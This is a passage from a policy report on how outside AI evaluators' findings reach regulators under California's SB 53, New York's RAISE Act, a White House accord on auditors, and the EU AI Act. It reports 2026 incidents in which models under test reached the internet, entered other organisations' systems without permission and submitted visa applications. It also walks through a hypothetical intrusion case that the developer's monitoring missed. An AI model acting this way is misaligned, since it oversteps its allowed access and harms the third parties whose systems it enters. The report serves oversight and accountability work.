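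Each year from 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider scientific developments, international standards and the views of academics, companies and others. Only the legislature can change the definitions, and SB 53 does not tell the department to reconsider the rest of the law, such as the lack of an audit requirement.

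### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature replace much of it with language based on SB 53, which it did in early 2026.

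| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the most duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | The same |
| Outside evaluators | Company must describe how it uses them and how far they took part | The same |
| Critical safety incidents | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | To a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours |
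| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| How the law can change | Yearly advice to the legislature on definitions | Legislature, and rules from the Department of Financial Services |

The last row could be the most important for outside evaluators. When a New York agency proposes a rule, state law requires it to publish an assessment of the public comments it received and explain why it rejected any significant alternatives. For example, if the Department of Financial Services proposed a rule on how companies should describe their test results, an evaluator could comment that the rule would let a company report a hacking test in which the model had no tools. The department would have to address that point if it was significant. In California, the evaluator could offer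 an opinion to the Department of Technology, but SB 53 does not require the department to answer.

New York's new office also has a better chance of building expertise because fees from AI companies will fund it. The Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers, and it is used to demanding documents from large companies that are reluctant to provide them.

Illinois has also passed a frontier law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and defends transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found much the same elements in state and international rules, along with requirements to protect model weights. A company that operates nationally can therefore prepare one set of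 documents for several authorities. But a weakness in the common approach, such as a company's freedom to choose a friendly evaluator, can also spread from one state to the next.

### How California and New York dropped audits

California and New York both considered compulsory audits. California's SB 1047, from 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The July 2025 version of SB 53 revived the requirement with a start date of 2030, but legislators removed it before the final vote to try to win over opponents. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required a yearly independent audit, but the version put to a vote in June 2025 did not.

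Hesitation was reasonable because few firms had the skill to audit a frontier developer and they had no agreed standard to apply. New York City's law on hiring tools had also shown that a government can require audits and learn very little from them. But a requirement starting in 2030 would have left more than four years to train auditors and write a standard, and companies that knew the date would have had a reason to help pay for both.

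Without the audits, companies themselves write the records these laws produce. An attorney general who suspects a report is wrong has to find evidence against it, and outside evaluators are one of the few sources.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state AI laws, and Republicans have tried several times to get it to do so. In 2025 Cruz wanted President Trump's main budget bill to include a moratorium on state AI rules, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried and failed to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill.

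In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some of the states' federal grants, including broadband funding. Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides* (2026) reported that the order was aimed at states with "cumbersome" rules and could face legal challenges. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the risk of losing broadband funding may lead some states not to pass new ones.

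The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, and the Senate draft of September would also have overridden them. A federal law is hard to pass partly because companies want one national rule in exchange for accepting audits or a duty of care, while many safety groups do not want to give up existing state laws. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September asked for federal rules as a minimum that states could exceed.

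By late November nobody had overridden the state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested each federal attempt since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC maintains that no president or agency can erase these laws. It is probably right about SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because Congress has not authorised any agency to override state law on frontier models. As a general statement, the claim is slightly too broad, because federal agencies can sometimes override state law when Congress has authorised them to.

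If Congress overrode state AI laws, evaluators could lose a legal route for their findings and might not get a federal one in return. A national law with licensed auditors and a power to block releases would give findings more legal force than SB 53 does. A moratorium on state laws with no federal replacement would leave evaluators with general laws on fraud and consumer protection, and perhaps not all of those.

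### Enforcement under general law

Authorities can also use laws that do not mention AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, and states have similar laws. A company that makes a false claim about its AI product can break these laws.

The FTC has already used government test results as evidence against a company. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of falsely claiming that its product was among the most accurate on the market and had no racial or gender bias. NIST, which had no power over IntelliVision, had tested the company's algorithms and ranked many others above them, and the FTC cited those results in its complaint. IntelliVision settled and agreed not to make such claims without proper tests to support them.

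An outside evaluator might receive the same treatment, but NIST's facial recognition tests had an advantage. Many companies had submitted software to the same public test for years, so IntelliVision would have struggled to argue that the method was unfair. A new test of one frontier model by a little-known group would be easier to challenge.

The FTC can also demand information without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, especially for harm to children. Such inquiries usually end in a report, but the FTC can use what it learns to open cases. This inquiry concerned a consumer product and did not cover AI's ability to hack or make weapons, areas in which the FTC has much less experience.

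In September 2026, the Florida attorney general sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They described this as one of several efforts by states and private litigants to act while Congress did not, in a month when Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills.

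A court order of this kind could do what no federal agency has the power to do. Outside findings would probably matter a great deal in deciding whether to grant it, because judges usually want evidence of a real danger before they restrict a business ahead of a trial. OpenAI's lawyers could question the evaluators, examine their methods and call their own experts, so a weak finding would carry little weight. But courts are poorly suited to designing safety rules for an industry. A judge would have to decide what counts as an independent guardrail, and the order would bind OpenAI but not its competitors. A state court might also struggle to justify controlling research that takes place in California and serves customers worldwide.

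### The intrusion case in California

Suppose the developer in the intrusion case is large enough for SB 53 and used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. The evaluator might first report the case through the Office of Emergency Services' public reporting channel. That would probably fail because the model attacked a practice network as instructed and nobody was hurt, so there was no critical safety incident. The office could pass the report on or ignore it.

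The attorney general is a better choice. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models". The developer stated that its model could not break into a network without human help, but the evaluator watched the model do so. To win, the attorney general would have to show that the statement was about catastrophic risk and not just hacking. An unsupervised cyberattack is on the law's list, but only if it could contribute to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The developer would reply that breaking into a practice network with a few machines falls far short of that.

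The developer would also have a defence. SB 53 excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. This defence would probably succeed if the developer ran serious tests before release and the model failed them all. It would be weaker if the evaluator had sent the developer the results in March and the developer repeated the claim in its next report in June. An evaluator who wants a finding to weaken this defence should therefore send it to the developer in writing and keep a copy.

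The attorney general could also bring a case if the developer had promised in its framework to test every model with common hacking tools, but its records showed that it had tested this one without them. That case would not require proving anything about catastrophic risk. The evaluator's result would not prove the breach by itself, but it could give the attorney general a reason to ask for the records. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, and one of them might supply the records first. The law does not similarly protect an outside evaluator if the developer complains that the evaluator breached its terms of use.

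The attorney general could also decline to act and would not have to tell the evaluator why. The evaluator could not bring its own suit under SB 53.

SB 53 would not apply to the developer if it had trained the model with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations and had no larger model, regardless of how many networks the model broke into. The evaluator could still send the result to the Department of Technology as evidence that the legislature had set the threshold too high.

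## Auditors hired by AI companies under the White House Accord

No federal law requires frontier developers to hire auditors, although some bills in Congress would. Six companies have promised President Trump that they will. On 29 September 2026, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and leaders of Google, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign. The Accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

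### The four layers

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the signed text at length. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is supposed to set up "four layers of controls and audits":

1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
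2. an internal team with the authority to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended";
4. an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

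The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They accepted that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and committed to the four layers whether or not that happens.

The Accord requires the external auditor to check only that a control works "as intended", not whether it is good enough. Suppose a company designs its monitoring to raise an alarm when an AI agent contacts more than 1,000 outside computers in an hour. The auditor could confirm that the alarm works and give the board committee a clean report, even though an agent that broke into a single hospital would not set it off. EY's audits of Facebook under the Digital Services Act had the same weakness when they used Meta's own definitions.

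### Where a finding stops

Suppose the developer in the intrusion case hires an auditor, who also finds that the model can break into a network without human help and that the developer's monitoring missed every attempt. The engineers who run the monitoring would try to fix it, and the internal team would check the fix. The auditor's report would go to the board committee, which could delay the next release, correct the published safety report, or accept management's assurance that the test was unrealistic.

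The Accord requires nothing after that. The company does not have to send the report to any authority, publish it or warn its customers. If the committee does not act, the auditor has no right under the Accord to take the finding to the government. This fits badly with the stated aim of giving customers and the public confidence in the technology, because they would have to trust a committee whose evidence they cannot read.

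Under section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, a financial auditor who finds serious illegality at a public company must report it to the board if management fails to correct it. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it misses that deadline, the auditor must send the report to the commission. The Accord has a similar reporting chain up to the board, but it does not require the auditor to report to a regulator if the company fails to do so.

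The evaluator who bought access as an ordinary customer is not part of any of the four layers. The board committee receives reports from the company's own teams and the auditors it hires, and has no duty to read anyone else's. The evaluator might still find it useful to write to the hired auditor, who could repeat the test with much better access and report the result to the board.

### The incidents of 2026

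The Accord's wording about hacking refers to a problem that occurred at three of the six companies during 2026, when models under test reached systems outside their test environments. Mascellino counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got onto the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents, and OpenAI's included the break-in at Hugging Face. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) reports that in October a State Department spokesman described a different kind of incident, in which an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications.

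The public knows about the hacking incidents mainly because the companies disclosed them. That is to the companies' credit, but an outsider cannot tell whether they disclosed every case, while an auditor with access to the test records could. Auditors are also well suited to checking whether a test environment has no connection to the internet, which is a much clearer question than whether a model is safe.

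On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) adds that, according to company emails, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

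If the report is right, OpenAI's staff had already spotted the danger, and another audit finding might have been treated the same way as their warnings. The Accord's board committee could help because it gives internal teams and auditors a way to bypass the executives. It would only work if the directors were willing to delay a product the executives wanted to release.

### The Super Intelligence Force

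President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force in early October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and defence undersecretary Emil Michael. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

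The Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so it cannot order a company to do anything or fine one that refuses. Its members keep whatever powers they have in their regular jobs.

The Force first acted in response to the visa applications, when its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), on 15 October the Force held its first official meeting and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on three kinds of risk, including "model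 control and accountability".

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes how the force's leaders divided the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the Accord. Michael is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). According to the White House, participants in the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

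### The December deadlines

The Accord originally set no dates. On 3 December the task force met representatives of the six signatories, with SpaceX now in place of xAI, which it owns. The White House then published a timetable. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes it.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December.

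A company can hire its auditor a month or more before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The board committee could also meet within weeks of the hire, when the auditor may have little to report. Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The Force may therefore reach the end of its 120 days without any completed audits from the companies that hire their first auditor in December.

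Neither the Accord nor the published timetable entitles the government to see the audit results. Officials will be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor, and they may learn of a break-in through Michael's incident-reporting system. That system could easily miss a weakness that auditors find before anyone has exploited it. The Force can ask for the audit reports, and a company might hand them over to stay on good terms with the administration, but it could also decline or send a summary.

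Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This would save officials from talking to each of the six companies separately. But if audit results were also sent through the Forum, officials might receive a single summary agreed by all the companies and be unable to tell which company had a given problem.

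### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, so the December deadline will probably matter more to the other four companies. In September, Amodei promised to give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products.

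Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the nonprofit METR had begun this work. Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors" in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside a model as it works.

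| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access and scope | Access like an employee's, for assessing risks and checking commitments | A separate agreed scope for each organisation |
| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments | The assessors publish independently |
| Company's control over a report | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the report | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

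Both arrangements go further than the Accord because the evaluators can publish. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic has no veto. The government sees a published finding at the same time as everyone else, and California's attorney general could use it as evidence. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

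The power to redact is reasonable for details that would help an attacker, but harder to judge for commercial secrets. Anthropic cites information about computing power as an example of commercially sensitive material, but redacting it could remove the number that determines whether California's SB 53 applies. A delay can also do harm if the company releases the model in the meantime, because customers would start using it before learning of the problem.

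An evaluator who wanted to alert the government privately would be in a weaker position. Anthropic has announced that it expects embedded evaluators to report incidents, but the announcement does not give them a legal right to do so. The evaluator could use California's public reporting channel, but most weaknesses will not meet SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, and the law's protection for employees who report dangers does not clearly cover people employed by another organization.

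Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need not only access but also expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes. Repeating a test is difficult when it depends on internal tools that only six outsiders can use. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could partly solve this by running the same tests at each. But a flaw in its method would then affect both companies' results.

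### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Accord, each company chooses its own auditor and probably pays it, although the Accord does not settle who pays. METR has long refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes one reason to be lenient, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to work on its premises.

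Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum would be $200 million a year, or 20 times the reported budget of the American government's institute.

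Under Anthropic's test of independence, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money. But in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to sell Claude to businesses, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained to use it, so a report that Claude was dangerous would also be bad for Accenture's business. An auditor can also have ties to a competitor of the company it assesses. Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI, had Anthropic as an investor in 2025.

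The sharpest criticism of METR's role is *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* by Gyges (2026), who answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit.

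The social ties are hard to avoid at present, since most people who understand frontier models have worked with the people who build them. Gyges's point about authority is more serious. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. A bank cannot remove its supervisors, who report to an authority that can restrict its business, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. The bad publicity that would follow gives METR some protection, but probably less in a dispute over a minor finding that few people would follow.

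### The missing standard

No public body accredits the Accord's auditors, and they have no common standard for what to check. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them.

In *Schellman CEO* (2026), an opinion column for Fortune, Avani Desai, the head of the audit firm Schellman, argued that the Accord has a "critical gap" because it does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her example is a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. If the firm also helped to design the controls, it would be assessing its own work.

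Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent checks on the auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would gain customers if companies had to buy them, an interest the column discloses. Her description of the gap is still accurate. Her support for accreditation calls for more caution, because rules modelled on accounting could favour firms like hers over small research groups that know more about how AI agents behave. Desai partly accepts this, since she wants both kinds of expertise and thinks neither automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system.

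Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues have proposed a way to make audits comparable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they check the company continuously, with methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

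An audit at any of these levels could satisfy the Accord. METR's access at Anthropic could support more than the first level, while an auditor hired in the last week of December for a short review might struggle to reach even the first. If the companies had to state the level of each audit, a bank choosing between two models could at least see that one had been inspected much more closely than the other. The level would not indicate what the auditor found, and someone independent would still have to confirm that the audit met that level.

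Congress faced a similar problem with financial audits after the scandals at Enron and other companies. In 2002 it created a board to register and inspect the auditors of public companies. It also barred those auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, and put an independent committee of each company's directors in charge of hiring and paying them. AI companies could adopt the last of these reforms without a law. The Accord already requires an independent board committee, but only to receive the auditor's report and oversee the work. If the committee also hired the auditor, executives could not replace an auditor they disliked.

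### The case for the Accord

President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". According to Duball, he argued that it is very hard for outsiders to get into models this complex. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse the models. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

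The company leaders were more cautious about what they had achieved. Zuckerberg and Amodei both described the Accord as a start. According to Basu, Huang saw no conflict between safety and innovation, because "safety is how trust is earned". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* quotes Amodei as saying that if the companies work with the president, "we can win safely".

Trump's point about complexity is a weak reason for self-policing. If outsiders find the models hard to understand, they need better access, which the Accord's third layer could give them. The better argument for the Accord is speed. Six companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months, while Congress passed nothing and California dropped an audit requirement that would have started in 2030. The first audits could also show legislators which tests are useful and what they cost, but only if legislators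 are allowed to read the results.

The Accord also depends on the companies' continued goodwill. Companies can easily keep a promise to hire an auditor in the months after a series of embarrassing break-ins, but they will find it harder when an auditor wants to delay a model that a competitor is about to match. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

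### Legal consequences of a voluntary promise

Other laws may give the Accord some force. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. Duball noticed that the commission was missing from Trump's list of agencies that would deal with misuse, but it does not need the Accord to act. California's SB 53 would hold a large developer to the audit if its published safety framework promised one, but the developer could leave the audit out of the framework.

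Lawsuits may be the more important route. Plaintiffs in a San Francisco class action over the Hugging Face break-in allege that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law. They argue that OpenAI cannot use the model's autonomy as a defense. Plaintiffs in such cases can usually demand relevant documents, and an auditor's report to the board would be an obvious request. A report that identified the weakness beforehand could do a company more damage in court than any penalty under SB 53.

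This gives companies a reason to fix what their auditors find. It also gives them a reason to ask for fewer findings in writing, or to hire the auditor through their lawyers and claim that the report is privileged. Courts do not always accept that claim. After a hacker stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report on the breach from the security firm Mandiant, and a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing.

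## How outside findings reach the EU AI Office

The White House Accord has no provision for sending an auditor's report beyond the company's board. In the European Union, a company that signs the Code of Practice promises to send its outside evaluators' reports to the AI Office. Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to demand documents, test a model itself and prepare fines. Evaluators whom no company has hired have no formal way under the AI Act to file a finding about a general-purpose model.

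### Which models face the heaviest duties

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning their advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples including chemical and biological incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

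A model can enter this class in two ways, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The first is by matching or exceeding the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, and can try to show that the model is an exception. The second way is for the Commission to designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

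Because the Commission can designate models that fall below the threshold, the EU's rules depend less on computing power than California's do. If the model in the intrusion case fell just below the threshold, the evaluator's result could help persuade the Commission to designate it. In California, the same result could only support advice to the legislature.

Article 55 of the Act gives developers of systemic-risk models four duties. They must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and they must protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

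None of these duties requires an outside evaluator. The Act's preamble mentions external testing only as an option, and the firmer requirement for it comes from the Code.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* for the Commission in 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to have outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect any trade secrets they see.

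The company must give outside evaluators enough access to test the model properly. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the kinds of access this can include under the Code, such as the model's internal activations, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests, which is close to the 30 days that American agencies get under Executive Order 14409.

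A company can skip the outside evaluation in two situations. The first is when it shows that, for the risk in question, the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. This will rarely help with a model more capable than any before it, but it could cover many smaller releases. The second is when the company looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, for example after keeping a public call open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is easier to abuse, because a company can offer terms that good evaluators will not accept.

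The results go into a "model report", which the company sends to the AI Office no later than the model's release. The report must include any available reports from the outside evaluators and explain why the company chose them. If no outside evaluator took part, the company must justify this under one of the two exceptions. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, while the public may get only a summary.

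This is much more than the White House Accord requires, but the AI Office may not read everything evaluators write. The Code does not override existing confidentiality agreements, so a contract between company and evaluator could keep a report out of the file. The AI Office could still demand the report from the company if it knew the report existed. The office receives the file only when the model goes on sale and does not have to approve the release, so customers may be using a model before any official has read about its weaknesses.

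The Code also provides for outside testing after release. Signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and publish criteria for choosing them. They promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as leaving users' private data alone. Signatories can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This protection resembles the one Longpre and colleagues proposed.

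The evaluator in the intrusion case bought access as an ordinary customer, so this promise probably does not apply. An evaluator who expects to find something serious would do better to apply for access under the Code before starting the tests. The company could reject the application, but only under criteria it had published.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Act's phrase "without undue delay" is open to interpretation, so the Code sets deadlines that run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

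| Incident | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | Within 5 days |
| Death of a person | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Within 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

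Signatories also have to look for incidents beyond their own records, including in research papers and news stories, and to tell outsiders how to report one. A published finding that a model had helped criminals attack a hospital could therefore start the reporting period, even if the company had not noticed the attack. The intrusion case would not, because nobody attacked a real network.

### Who signed the Code

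Most leading Western developers signed the Code in 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to a copy of the Commission's page on the website AI for Less Suffering. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code went far beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list of signatories that summer.

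A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties. Article 55 requires it to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Meta could in principle satisfy the Commission using its own methods, without outside evaluators. But the Commission has warned that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials will know less about how they comply. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

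The commitments in the Code about outside evaluators have some legal weight, although signing is voluntary. A signatory that ignores them loses the easiest way to show that it complies with the AI Act, and the AI Office has an obvious reason to ask about those commitments first. Ignoring them does not automatically break the Act.

### Who can file with the AI Office

The AI Office accepts formal reports through four channels, which differ mainly in who may use them.

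| Channel | Who may use it | Covers breaches of Article 55 | What the AI Office has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel | Yes | Inform the member states' AI Board before it uses its powers; it may also decide not to use them |
| Downstream complaint (Article 89) | Companies that build AI systems on the model | Yes | Examine the complaint and tell the company if it is ineligible |
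| General complaint (Article 85) | Anyone | No | Take the complaint into account when supervising AI systems |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the developer | Yes | Protect the whistleblower's identity |

The qualified alert carries the most authority. Under *Article 90*, as published by the European Commission, the scientific panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact at the developer. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, a simple majority of the panel, at least 31 of the 60 experts, must approve it.

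The Act lets the panel include information it has gathered itself, so an outside evaluator could send a result to a panel member and hope that enough colleagues find it convincing. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer to help it check the result. But the panel does not have to consider what outsiders send, and most of its members have other jobs. Its experts must be independent of every AI developer, according to Springlex (2025). That could exclude evaluators who now work at these companies and know the models best.

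A complaint under *Article 89* needs no vote, but only "downstream providers" may file one, such as a firm that sells a customer service system built on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to identify themselves, explain why they qualify and give enough detail for officials to assess the alleged breach. It also encourages them to attach evidence, which could include an outside audit. The evaluator in the intrusion case could therefore take the result to a company that uses the model and ask it to complain, though that company might hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on. An evaluator that sells its own security product built on the model might qualify to file a complaint itself, but one that only bought access and ran tests probably would not.

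Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain about any breach of the AI Act, and authorities must take the complaint into account, according to the text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The complaint goes to a market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems, the finished products that people use. This authority is usually a national body, but the AI Office takes on the role when the same company makes both the system and the model underneath, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

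Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* to report that a chatbot fails to tell users they are talking to a machine. But the Commission excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set the core duties for general-purpose models, so the tool would not cover a complaint that a developer tested its model badly. A national authority could not act on that complaint alone either, because only the Commission can enforce those duties. The authority could ask the Commission to use its powers if it needed help with its own work, but the complainant would first have to persuade the authority to ask.

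The whistleblower tool is the only public channel that accepts anonymous reports. People can send documents and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The tool covers employees, contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, interprets it as covering suppliers too.

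An auditor hired by a developer could therefore use the tool if the board suppressed a report. The tool is therefore more useful to the auditors in the White House Accord than anything in the Accord itself, at least when the developer sells its model in Europe. EU protection from retaliation started only in August 2026, and AIWI connects it to contracts governed by EU law, so an American auditor with an American contract should get legal advice before relying on it. The evaluator in the intrusion case has no professional connection to the developer beyond a paid account, and so probably can't use the tool.

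An independent auditor has no direct right to file a finding that a developer has broken Article 55. Anyone can still email the AI Office, and the EU treaties entitle citizens to an answer when they write to an EU institution in one of its official languages. But an acknowledgement would be enough, and the AI Office does not have to assess the finding or explain why it did not act.

The Commission can use evidence from any source, as it did with outside studies in its case against X, so the missing right may matter less than it seems. Publishing a careful report might get findings to the AI Office faster than trying to qualify for a formal channel, but the evaluator would still not know whether anyone there had read it.

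### From an information request to a fine

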